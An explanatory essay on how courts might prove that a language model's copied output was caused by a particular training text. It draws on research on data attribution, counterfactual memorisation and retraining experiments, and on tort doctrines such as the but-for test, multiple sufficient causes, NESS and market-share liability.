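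In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) picked 50 facts that a small language model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The fine-tuning data contained 11,522 examples labelled as stating those facts. When the researchers removed all of them and repeated the fine-tuning without them, accuracy on the 50 facts fell by only 9 percentage points, from an average of 86%. Removing the same number of examples chosen by a gradient method instead lowered accuracy by 46 points.

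Under the but-for test, the examples that stated the facts were mostly unnecessary for the model to answer correctly. The gradient method tended to pick examples that taught the model how to answer a type of question, and removing them also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by about 14 points. The original model may also already have partly learned some of the answers. A model can learn a fact in many ways, and can sometimes guess it.

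Yu and colleagues got a very different result when they fine-tuned a model on documents about invented functions, each of which had a made-up name and always returned the same value. Those documents were the only possible source of the right answers. BM25, which matches words, found nearly all of these documents, even when the researchers added decoys that imitated the wording of the query. It worked because the made-up names appeared nowhere else. The standard gradient methods did much worse, and most failed almost completely, though the researchers fixed several by changing how they calculated the scores.

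Other recent comparisons did not retrain models, so they cannot settle which method is right, but they show how much the answer depends on the method. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 documents by BM25 and by a gradient method for each of 100 prompts. In a 1-billion-weight model, the two top-100 lists had 11% of their entries in common. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods and found low agreement between those based on different kinds of information, such as gradients and shared words. Some developers avoid the causal claim. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can list the training texts most similar to its output,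 and states that this similarity is "not causation".

### Why long exact matches are different

A passage of distinctive prose is more like the made-up functions than a famous person's birthplace, because a model that has never trained on a particular novel cannot work out that novel's exact wording from general knowledge.

Suppose such a model gave each of the author's next tokens a probability of 50%, which is high for literary prose. The chance of producing fifty tokens in a row would be 0.5 to the fiftieth power, or less than one in a quadrillion. A plaintiff who made a hundred billion attempts would have only about a one in ten thousand chance of getting a false match. This fits what Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured on a novel published after the models' training ended.

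A resemblance in style is much weaker evidence. Thousands of crime novels have a weary detective who narrates in short sentences, and a model trained on all but one of them would probably still write that way. The resemblance is therefore about as likely without the plaintiff's book in the corpus as with it. Resemblances in plot and character fall in between, depending on how unusual the plot or character is.

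A long match can still come from a common source, such as a popular quotation that the novel itself borrowed. This is the defence from *Heim*, and a court can address it by checking whether the matching words were original to the plaintiff. The court should also check that the text did not come from the user's prompt or from a web search that the chatbot ran while answering. A long match that passes these checks is very strong evidence that some copy of the work was in the training data and contributed to the output.

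### Training on synthetic text

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, argue that developers could defeat this kind of proof by training on synthetic text, which is text generated by another model. A developer trains a model on copyrighted books, removes obvious copies from its outputs, and uses the rest to train a second model, whose outputs may train a third. The later models never train on the books, so an author would struggle to prove access, and any remaining overlap would look like coincidence.

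Their remedy borrows from the criminal-law rule that excludes evidence obtained through an illegal search. If a court finds that the first model's training infringed copyright, it would presume that models derived mainly from that model's outputs or weights are tainted too. The developer of a later model could rebut this by proving that the model has an independent and lawful lineage, or that the developer has removed the taint.

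In the invented example, suppose that a second developer trains a model only on text generated by the first developer's model. If the passage from the novel gets past the filter often enough, the second model may memorise it and output it word for word. The match would still be just as improbable without the novel. The second developer may never have had the book file, but *Arnstein* allows a jury to infer copying from a striking similarity without separate evidence of access. Training on synthetic text makes the route from the novel to the output harder to trace, but a long exact match is still strong evidence that the passage came from the novel.

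If the filter works and the second model produces nothing like the novel, the author loses the evidence of similarity but probably has no claim over the output either. The author can still sue the first developer for copying the book. Mukherjee and Chang would also make it unlawful to sell the second model, even if nobody can point to a similar output. That would create a new kind of liability, not just replace lost evidence.

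Their argument is strongest for close paraphrase. A second model might reproduce the novel's scenes and characters in different words, which can infringe copyright without leaving an exact match. Some evidence suggests that a reworded text can still influence a model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, a document and its translation change the weights in more similar ways, so they act more like exact duplicates in training. But the experiment compared gradients, not outputs. A French translation might teach a model the plot of an English novel, but it could not supply the author's exact English sentences.

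The presumption would sensibly put the burden of proof on the party that has the training records, but it would not establish but-for causation. The first model would have generated almost all of the same synthetic text without any one novel, so a later model's descent from it is weak evidence that the novel affected a particular output, and is closer to evidence of access.

### Which copy and which training decision

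When the model completes a passage exactly, the match shows that the words came from the novel, but not whether the model learned them from the book file, the web quotations or both, since the file and the quotations contain the same words. The likelihood ratio, which was enormous for copying against coincidence, may therefore be close to one for the file against the quotations.

Differences between the copies can help identify which ones the model learned from. If the web pages share a misquotation and the model repeats it, the quotations probably contributed. If the model continues past the quoted passage and reproduces the next page of the novel, which nobody has quoted online, that page must have come from the file. But this does not show that the file was necessary for the quoted passage, which the model might have memorised from the web pages alone.

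Resemblance is even less informative about training decisions, which leave no telltale errors such as misprints in the passage. The number of passes over the books and the size of the model affect how likely the model is to memorise the passage, but they don't change its words. Finding out whether any of these choices mattered, or whether the file did, requires comparing the model with one trained differently, or estimating what such a model would have done.

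## The but-for test as an experiment: retraining without the work

The direct way to apply the but-for test to the book file is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the file, training the model again with everything else unchanged, and checking whether the new model still completes the passage. A developer that has kept its corpus and settings can run this experiment if it can afford to, whereas the jury in *Doull* could only imagine what would have happened to the patient if the nurse practitioner had made the diagnosis.

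The developer has to decide what to delete. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted the sequences that a model could complete from its training data and retrained it from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, often because near-copies remained in the corpus. In the invented example, the conduct in question is including the book file, so the developer deletes that file and keeps the web quotations.

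### Counterfactual memorisation

Training is partly random, so researchers compare averages over many runs instead of one model with another. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation this way for image classifiers, which attach labels such as "bird" to pictures:

memorisation of a picture = P(correct label if the picture was in the training data) − P(correct label if it was not)

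Both probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, and the rest of the data stays the same. An ordinary picture of a bird scores near zero, because the model can learn to label it correctly from the other bird pictures. A picture of a bird labelled "bus" scores high if the model gives that label, because nothing else in the data would lead it to do so. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the difference exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5.

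Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the definition to text:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) when S contains x] − E[M(A(S), x) when S does not contain x]

Here x is the text, S is a random subset of the corpus, and A is the training procedure, so A(S) is the model that results from training on S. M measures how well that model does on x, and E is the average over many subsets and many runs. The formula gives the average score of models trained on the text minus the average score of models trained without it. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for image generators, using the log-probability of generating a picture.

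For M, Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the real text before each one. This is a poor score for a copyright case because a model could go from 30% of the tokens to 90% and still fail to complete a run of fifty under greedy decoding, which requires all fifty to be right. A better score for a court would be 1 if the model completes the passage and 0 if it doesn't. The two averages would then be the rates at which models trained with and without the text reproduce the passage.

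Estimating these averages takes many training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculate that measuring one item with a standard error of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs without it. For a collection of 50,000 pictures and an error below 0.1, that comes to millions of runs. They instead trained each model on a random subset of the data, so that for any picture they could sort the same models into those that had trained on it and those that had not. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the data.

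An author with one novel does not need this shortcut, because measuring one item to within 0.1 takes hundreds of training runs, not millions. The shortcut also changes the comparison, because a random quarter of the corpus leaves out most of the web quotations, whether or not it includes the book file. The but-for test compares the real corpus with the same corpus minus the file, so leave-one-out retraining fits it better. Random subsets would make more sense if thousands of authors sued together, since they could all use the same set of models.

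Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three collections (news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia). Each model had about 112 million weights and was trained on a random quarter of its collection, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. The texts with the highest scores were mostly odd ones, such as announcements in capital letters, recipes set out as lists, and pages that mixed languages. Reports of specific news events scored in the middle. Pages generated from a template scored low, as did texts with many near-copies, because models that missed one copy usually trained on another.

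Memorisation grew with the number of passes over the data. Even after 60 passes, far more than developers of large models usually make, 85% of the news articles had never had a memorisation score above 0.2. For most texts, then, training on the text made only a modest difference to how well the model predicted it.

### Choosing the comparison

More recent research has mostly changed what the trained model is compared with. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can get better at predicting a text it never trains on, simply by learning the language. If training continues for long enough, the loss on that text starts to rise again as the model memorises other texts. Counterfactual memorisation compares the two models at the same point in training. Ghosh and colleagues propose a stricter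 measure, contextual memorisation, which uses the lowest loss that the model without the text ever reached:

score = (lowest loss without the text − current loss with the text) ÷ lowest loss without the text

The contextual score is provably never higher than the equivalent counterfactual score, and contextual memorisation never begins earlier. It is a sensible measure of how much a model has learned by rote. The but-for test, however, concerns what would have happened without the novel, and a developer that left it out would presumably have trained for just as long. The right comparison is therefore the loss at the end of that training, even if the loss was lower earlier on. For a fifty-token passage from a novel, the two measures should mostly agree, because training on general English would not teach a model the exact words.

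Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid retraining by comparing how the same model responds to different openings. They measure how likely the model is to produce a continuation after its original opening, and divide that by the continuation's average likelihood after openings from other training texts. "United States of America" is fairly likely after many openings, so its ratio is low, which suggests that the model has learned a common phrase. When they applied the test to the largest OPT and Llama models they studied, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled memorised failed it.

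Tiwari and colleagues checked their ratio by retraining a small model repeatedly, leaving out a different one of 50 Wikipedia snippets each time. The ratio's correlation with counterfactual memorisation was 0.71, which is good for a method that needs only one model. But all the snippets ended in a name, and names are much easier to guess than a page of fiction. A distinctive passage from a novel would probably pass the test easily, whether the model had learned it from the book file or from the web quotations.

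Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) cut the number of models to two in *TRAP*. They split a collection of documents at random into halves and fine-tune one model on each. For a document in the first half, the score is the average log-probability per token under the first model minus the average under the second. This is an unbiased estimate of counterfactual memorisation, meaning that it would be right on average over many random splits and seeds. The score from a single pair of models can still be far off, because chance differences in the split and the two training runs also affect it. One pair would give every author in a class action a score, but chance differences between the two runs would affect all the scores, so averaging over thousands of books would not remove them.

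### Why one retrained model is weak evidence

Suppose the developer in the invented example retrains once without the book file, and the new model does not complete the passage. The author will say this proves causation. But one run in five fails to complete the passage even with the file in the corpus, so the developer can answer that this run would have failed anyway.

The same problem can hurt the author. Suppose that, without the file, 30% of runs would still produce a model that completes the passage, having learned it from the quotations. The developer then has a 30% chance of getting a result that suggests the file made no difference, although it makes a big difference on average. A failure to complete the passage is 3.5 times as likely if the file matters this much (70%) as if it makes no difference (20%), so a failure is some evidence against the developer, but not much to base a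 verdict on.

The effect of changing the seed depends on what you measure. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses of 300-million-weight models that differed only in their seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.008, so by this measure the models were almost equally good. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty training runs of small models, also found that training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs.

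Two models with a similar average loss may still produce different passages. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained from different random seeds give to each next token. The models agreed more on common words and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare words and words that carry content. Models from different seeds therefore probably differ most on the wording that makes a novel distinctive. Late in training, larger models came back into agreement faster, while small ones never did, so the problem may be less severe for a large commercial model.

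Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained models on different random subsets of the data, repeating each training with several seeds, to compare how much variance the seed and the subset each caused in the models' outputs. For a small image classifier, changing the seed produced 3.43 times as much variance as changing the subset. The ratio was 0.39 for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia text, and 0.19 for another language model on a question-and-answer task. These ratios are for removing a whole fraction of the data. Removing a single book would normally change the outputs much less, so the seed would matter more in comparison.

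Vary and colleagues estimate the variance due to the seed from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. This avoids a lot of retraining when testing an attribution method over many subsets, but a question about one book still requires repeated runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that researchers can detect and even predict the effect of leaving out a single training item, but only by averaging over a very large number of seeds.

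### One passage in 32 training runs

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, avoided much of this problem by keeping the seed fixed. They trained 32 GPT-2 models, each with 124 million weights, from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each model trained for 9,536 steps, with a batch of 256 rows of text per step. At step 200, when the learning rate reached its peak, the researchers replaced one row of the batch with a row containing a 194-token passage.

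The experiment had four conditions, each run with the same eight seeds. In the first, the passage was a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer in 1964. In the second, it was an invented account of a session pianist called Gizmo Harrington. In the third, it was random keyboard characters, and the fourth left the original row unchanged. Up to step 199, the four models that shared a seed had identical weights, which the researchers confirmed by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. Training after that was deterministic, so any later difference between the four came from that one row.

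Fifty steps later, the models had measurably learned the passages. Speck and Shepard compared the models that had trained on the invented prose passage with those that had trained on the true one. Each group had a lower loss on the passage it had seen than the other group did, by 0.039 nats per token for the invented passage and 0.044 for the true one. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) Both differences were in the same direction for all eight seeds, and chance would produce either of them less than once in ten thousand experiments.

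Differences of this size are far too small to amount to memorisation. Over fifty tokens they add up to about two nats, which makes an exact copy roughly seven to nine times as likely. But even the finished models had a loss of about 3.2 nats per token on unseen text. At that loss, the chance of producing fifty given tokens in a row is below one in 10⁶⁹, and multiplying it by nine makes no practical difference.

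By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer distinguish either effect from zero. The estimates were 0.0095 nats for the invented passage and −0.0093 for the true one. The smallest effect that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.025 nats for the invented passage, so the original effect of 0.039 would probably have been detected if it had lasted. For the true passage, the threshold was 0.079 nats, nearly twice the original effect, so the models could have kept everything they had learned about Jimmie Nicol without the experiment detecting it.

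The weights changed much more than the models' behaviour did. At the end of training, the weights of a model with a replaced row were 44% as far from those of its untouched twin as the weights of two models with different seeds were from each other. Random characters moved the weights about as far as prose did. But blending a model's weights with its twin's raised the loss only 3% as much as blending the weights of models with different seeds, which suggests that the twins had remained functionally close.

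The effect that matters is the model's ability to reproduce the passage. An effect on the weights is not enough to prove causation, because almost any row of training text, even random characters, is a but-for cause of the finished model's exact weights.

At the end of training in this experiment, one group of models differed from their untouched twins by 0.052 nats on a passage they had not been trained on. Speck and Shepard attribute this to a drift shared by all the models with a replaced row. Someone comparing the models only with their twins could have mistaken that drift for an effect of the passage. An expert testing the book file should therefore compare models trained on it both with models trained on another book in its place and with models trained with a gap where the file was.

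It is uncertain how far the result applies to commercial models. Speck and Shepard used one small model size, one corpus and one pair of prose passages, and showed each passage to a model once, when training was 2% complete. The developer in the invented example made three passes over the book, and the web quotations repeated the passage as well. A larger model might also have retained more from a single exposure. The researchers' main preregistered test concerned the weights, and they only later added the measurements of what the models had learned. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that a model can learn something from a text and lose most or all of it before training ends. Proving that the novel affected the model at some stage therefore does not prove that the released model depends on it.

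### From two rates to "more likely than not"

Suppose the developer in the invented example runs the full experiment. It trains 20 models with the book file, and 16 of them complete the passage. It trains another 20 without the file, and 6 of them do. The rates are 80% and 30%, so the counterfactual memorisation of the passage is 0.5.

The court already knows that the model in the case completed the passage, so it needs a different number. This is the probability, given that fact, that the model would not have completed the passage without the file. Tian and Pearl (2013) call this the probability of necessity in *Probabilities of Causation*. It is the closest mathematical equivalent to the but-for test on the balance of probabilities.

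The two rates do not determine this probability exactly. Imagine 20 seeds, each tried once with the file and once without. With the file, 16 seeds lead to the passage, and without it, 6 do. If all 6 are among the 16, the file was necessary in the other 10, or 62.5% of the cases where the passage appeared. But the overlap could be smaller. Four seeds fail with the file, and all four might have succeeded without it. Then only 2 of the 16 would also have succeeded without the file, and it was necessary in 14, or 87.5%. Tian and Pearl's general formula gives the same limits:

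(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) ÷ p₁

Here p₁ is the rate with the file and p₀ is the rate without it. If p₁ is smaller than p₀, the lower limit is zero. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.3, the lower limit is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and the upper limit is 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875. Both are above one half, so if these rates are right, the file was more likely than not a but-for cause of the copied passage.

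If adding the file could never stop a model from completing the passage, the probability would be exactly 0.625. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It may not hold, because training is so sensitive to small changes that adding the file might occasionally prevent a model from memorising the quotations. The author does not need to settle this, because the probability is at least 0.625 either way.

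The formula assumes that nothing else links the presence of the file to the chance of reproducing the passage. Tian and Pearl show why this matters with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients who were given the drug died, against 14 of 1,000 who were not, which suggests that it rarely kills. Outside the trial, where patients chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users died, against 28 of 1,000 non-users. Together, the figures show that the patients who would have died anyway were all avoiding the drug, so it must have killed both of the users who died. Retraining experiments avoid this problem as long as the developer assigns seeds without regard to which runs include the file, and uses the same settings as for the original model.

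US courts have used a similar calculation in toxic torts, which are lawsuits over harm from substances such as drugs and chemicals. If a disease affects one in a thousand people who were not exposed to a chemical and three in a thousand who were, about two of every three cases among the exposed would not have happened without it, though nobody can tell which ones. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required exposure to more than double the risk, because the lower limit on the probability of necessity then passes one half. In the invented example, the file multiplies the chance of the passage by about 2.7, so it would meet this rule.

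The rule is cautious because if exposure less than doubles the risk, the lower limit falls below one half, but the true probability may still be above one half. The rule also depends on the ratio of the two rates, while counterfactual memorisation is the difference between them, so the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

| Passage appears with the file | Passage appears without it | Difference | Ratio | Probability that the file was necessary |
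|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 0.50 | 2.7 | 62.5% to 87.5% |
| 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 1.6 | 37.5% to 62.5% |
| 95% | 55% | 0.40 | 1.7 | 42% to 47% |
| 3% | 1% | 0.02 | 3.0 | 67% to 100% |

In the last row, the file makes little difference in most runs, and a researcher would say that models do not memorise the passage. Yet if the model in the case is one of the rare ones that do, the file was probably necessary. In the row above, the file has a large effect, but the passage would appear so often without it that the author cannot show the file was necessary. An expert who reports only a counterfactual memorisation score has therefore not answered the legal question, because the court needs the rates both with and without the file.

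The calculation so far treats the rates as exact, but 20 runs of each kind give only rough estimates. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for the ratio at about 1.3 to 5.4. The lower limit on the probability of necessity could therefore be from 0.24 to 0.81, and the upper limit could be as high as 1. If 9 of the 20 runs without the file had completed the passage instead of 6, the estimated range would have been 0.44 to 0.69, and the author could no longer be sure of winning on these figures.

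The experiment can still be useful, because a civil court does not require 95% confidence. If a statistician starts by treating every possible pair of rates as equally likely, updates on the 40 results, and averages over the remaining uncertainty, the lower limit is about 0.58. That is lower than 0.625 but still above the one half that "more likely than not" requires. If the rates stayed the same, the author would need about 120 runs of each kind to put the whole 95% interval for the lower limit above one half.

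More runs would make the limits more precise, but would not close the gap between 0.625 and 0.875. Closing it takes more information about how the cause works, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains for causal problems in general. In a training experiment, the obvious extra information is the seed. If the developer used the same 20 seeds with and without the file, as Speck and Shepard did with their replaced row, it could count how many of the 16 successful seeds fail without the file.

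If the developer also recorded the seed of the model in the case, it could retrain from that seed to estimate what this particular run would have produced without the book. Even then, there might be no single answer. Deleting the book moves later texts into different batches, and filling the gap requires choosing a replacement, which could itself change whether the model completes the passage. The developer could try many replacements with the original seed and count how often the passage disappears. The result would still be a probability, but it would apply to the model in the case rather than to models trained in the same way.

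## When several sources would each have been enough

In the retraining experiment, removing the book file cut the chance of the copied passage from 80% to 30%. The result could be very different if many more websites had quoted the passage. Suppose that 300 had, and that the developer trained four groups of models:

| Book file | Web quotations | Models that complete the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Included | Included | 80% |
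| Removed | Included | 78% |
| Included | Removed | 78% |
| Removed | Removed | 1% |

Tian and Pearl's formula now puts the probability that the file was necessary between 2.5% and 27.5%, so the file fails the but-for test. The quotations fail it by the same margin. But when the developer removes both, the passage almost disappears, and the probability that the two sources together were necessary is at least 98.75%. In this case of overdetermination, the passage clearly came from the novel, but the developer can truthfully say of each source that the other would probably have been enough.

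More training runs do not solve this problem. The developer would need about 6,500 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 78%, and detecting it would only confirm that the difference is small.

### Two fires and one house

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a locomotive merged with another fire of uncertain origin and burned the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the jury could find the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same damage. Otherwise two careless people could each escape liability because the other's negligence would have been enough, a result that Open Casebook's *XIV. Causation*, a chapter of a torts casebook, calls perverse.

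Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) made this a rule. When several acts operate at the same time and each would have been a but-for cause without the others, each counts as a factual cause. The law professor Anthony Sebok (2024) explains that section 27 follows *Anderson* and applies whether the other cause was wrongful or innocent. Courts had not always agreed about innocent causes. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held a railway liable for one of two merged fires, but suggested that it would not have been liable if the other had started naturally.

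Section 27 requires comparing models trained on the file alone with models trained on neither source, and retraining makes this possible. The memorisation rates are 78% and 1%, respectively, so without the quotations, the file would almost certainly have been necessary. The same is true of the quotations without the file, so both are factual causes. However, the American Law Institute wrote section 27 for physical and emotional harm, so a copyright court would have to apply it by analogy.

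A developer might rely on the requirement that the causes operate at the same time. A fire that arrives after the house has burned down is not a cause of the damage, and the developer could argue that the model had already memorised the passage from the quotations before it reached the book file. But a model can lose what it has learned, and later copies can reinforce earlier ones. It makes more sense to compare the burned house to the finished model, and to count every source the developer used before training ended.

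The problem is also much smaller when one defendant is responsible for both sources. The developer in the example trained on both the file and the quotations. If it had no right to use either, a court can treat training on copies of the novel as a single course of conduct, which easily passes the ordinary but-for test. The Munich court in effect did this with the song lyrics when it declined to work out which copies the model had learned from. Overdetermination is a real obstacle only if the developer had a licence or a defence for one of the sources, or if different defendants were responsible for them.

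Section 27 can also cover causes that are too weak to produce the harm alone. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, three people independently lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls off. Any two of them could have pushed it off without the third, but none could have done it alone. All three are factual causes under Section 27.

The reasoning of the car illustration is harder to apply to thousands of people. If 5,000 web pages quote the passage and any 500 of them would be enough for the model to memorise it, all 5,000 are factual causes under that reasoning. Section 36 of the Restatement excuses an actor whose conduct contributed only trivially to the whole. That rule works well when there is a large cause alongside a small one, but it could excuse everyone when all the causes are small.

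Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2022) discussed a related problem with COVID-19. Once the virus was almost everywhere, plaintiffs could rarely show that one careless person had infected them. The rule on multiple sufficient causes therefore looked newly useful, even as critics were urging the American Law Institute to abandon it.

### Substantial factors

The idea of a substantial element in *Anderson* resembles a broader test that treats conduct as a cause if it was a substantial factor in producing the harm. Section 432 of the Restatement (Second), which Bloomberg Law's *Putting the 'but for' Back into Concurrent Causation* reproduces, kept this test close to the but-for test. Conduct was not a substantial factor if the harm would have happened anyway, unless two active forces were each sufficient to cause it. The book file would qualify under that exception.

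New York's jury instructions give jurors more freedom. As Clarida quotes them, a substantial cause "cannot be slight or trivial", but a cause can be substantial even if the jury assigns it only a small percentage. Clarida argues that courts should use these tort principles in copyright cases about automated systems.

A jury in the example would have difficulty deciding what to assign a percentage to. The file raises the chance of the passage by 2 percentage points if the quotations are already in the corpus, which makes it look trivial, and by 77 points if they are not, which makes it look decisive. The instruction gives no reason to prefer either figure. If 5,000 pages contributed equally, each page's share would be 0.02%, and a jury might well find every one of them trivial.

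The Restatement (Third) dropped the substantial-factor test in 2010. Garmisa (2021) reports that this change helped persuade the court in *Doull* to prefer the but-for test in most cases with several alleged causes. The court kept an exception for multiple sufficient causes. The lawyer Tory Weigand, writing about Massachusetts law, also urges restraint in replacing the but-for test with the substantial-factor test in cases with several causes or defendants.

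### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a more exact alternative in the 1980s, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the result. The condition only has to be necessary to that set, so it still counts as a cause if another set would also have been enough.

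Each of the two fires passes the test because it belongs to a set of conditions (that fire, dry wood and wind) that was enough to burn the house but would not have been enough without that fire. The book file can pass in the same way, as part of a set that includes the developer's settings and the random seed but not the quotations.

The seed has to be in the set because the file and settings alone produce the passage only 78% of the time, so they are not sufficient without it. If 100 seeds were each tried with every combination of sources, 80 would produce the passage with both sources and 78 with the file alone. Because there are only 100 seeds, at least 58 must succeed in both conditions. At most one of those also succeeds with neither source, so the file was a necessary element of a sufficient set for at least 57 of the 80 seeds that succeed with both sources, or 71%. The file was therefore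 more likely than not a NESS cause, even though it was probably not a but-for cause.

NESS handles two large sources better than any of the other tests, but with thousands of sources it counts too many as causes. Each of the 5,000 pages is a cause, because it can be combined with 499 others to make a set that is enough, and the 499 are not enough without it. If the book file had as much effect as 400 of the pages, it would be a cause too, but the test would rank it no higher than a single blog post. Experiments also could not check every possible set, because the number of ways to choose 500 pages from 5,000 is astronomically large.

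### When nobody knows which source was responsible

*Summers v. Tice* (1948) involved a different kind of uncertainty. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Only one of the two could have fired that pellet, but nobody could tell which. The California Supreme Court required each of them to prove that he had not fired it, and held both liable because neither could.

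Suppose one company supplied the developer with the book file, another supplied the web pages, and the author sues both. A court might borrow *Summers* and shift the burden of proof to the companies. But under an ordinary but-for test, each could meet that burden by retraining without its own material and pointing to the 78%. Shifting the burden helps when evidence is missing, but in an overdetermined case even excellent evidence may clear both defendants, so the author would also need section 27 or NESS.

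*Summers* also depended on both hunters having been careless. If the quotations were lawful, one of the possible sources involves no wrongdoer. And it seems much less fair to make a defendant pay for the whole injury when there are thousands of possible sources than when there are two.

The California Supreme Court faced a version of that last problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The plaintiff had developed a tumour after her mother took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

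Market share was a reasonable stand-in for probability because the companies made the drug to the same formula, but training texts differ much more. If a court counted how often the passage appeared in training, three passes over the file would make up about 1% of the total, with 300 quotations used once each making up the rest. Yet with the file alone, the model would have produced the passage 78% of the time. The court in *Sindell* also assumed that one company had made the pills in question, whereas hundreds of texts can each change the same weights.

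A court that wanted to apportion responsibility could use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It averages what each source adds over every order in which the sources could be added. The file adds 77 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, for an average of 39.5. The quotations get the same figure, and the two add up to the whole 79-point effect. This is a sensible way to divide damages between two wrongful sources. With thousands of sources, an exact calculation would need a rate for every combination, and it would be impossible to retrain the model enough times to measure them all.

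### Why retraining without the work may not clear the developer

Machine unlearning is a field of research that tries to remove the effects of chosen training data from a model. Researchers often call retraining from scratch its "gold standard", because data that the developer has left out cannot affect the new weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, examine what such a model could prove in a copyright case. A developer might argue as follows:

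1. The plaintiff must prove that the output derives from their work.
2. If a model trained without the work would still produce a similar output, the work did not cause the output.
3. The developer has trained a model without the work, and it still produces a similar output.
4. The work therefore did not cause the output, which counts as independent creation.

Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect". It is very hard to ensure that the new model really trained without the work, because the corpus may contain other copies of it or works derived from it. Some of those may be fair uses but can still influence the output.

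Their example is CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on pictures whose creators had released them under Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain personal photographs in which he appeared, such as pictures from Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model can generate a figure that a court might find substantially similar to Disney's character.

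CommonCanvas shows that a model can learn a protected design from other people's pictures of it. It doesn't show what Disney's own pictures would have added, because nobody trained a second version with them. Learning the design this way would not count as independent creation, just as it would not for an artist who drew Mickey Mouse after seeing only holiday photographs.

The developer's argument fails because "without the work" can mean without one file or without the author's words anywhere in the corpus. The developer's experiment is good evidence only about the file. In the example, the rate was still 78% after the file was removed, so including it probably was not a but-for cause. To establish independent creation, the developer would have to remove all the author's words from the corpus, and then the rate falls to 1%. Even that 1% probably comes from fragments or near-copies that the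 developer missed, since coincidence is very unlikely to produce fifty matching tokens.

A plaintiff could try the reverse argument that if a model trained without the work produces something significantly different, the work must have caused the original output. Bogen and colleagues find this "perhaps more convincing, but also flawed". Training is not deterministic, so a difference between two models may be unrelated to the missing work. It can also be hard to decide whether two sets of outputs differ in a way that matters to copyright law, although this is easier when the output is an exact passage.

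The plaintiff can answer the objection by comparing many runs instead of two. With rates of 80% and 1%, even 20 runs of each kind would rule out chance. More runs don't help the developer's argument, because every retrained model will learn from any copies left in the corpus. The developer has to find and remove the whole family of copies, and experiments suggest that this is harder than it sounds.

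### Near-copies and removed text

Liu and colleagues tested several ways of removing text from training data. They collected about 150,000 sequences of fifty tokens whose second half a model with 1.6 billion weights completed exactly when given the first. When they deleted only exact copies of these sequences and retrained the model, it still completed 40% of them. A much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of fifty tokens that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, cut the figure to about 1%. Many of the remaining sequences were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

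The strict filter also deleted about 31% of the corpus. A model trained on what remained would differ from the original in many ways, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of the removed sequences. A developer removing one passage would delete far less than Liu and colleagues did, but would still have to choose between a loose filter that leaves copies behind and a strict one that removes text unrelated to the novel.

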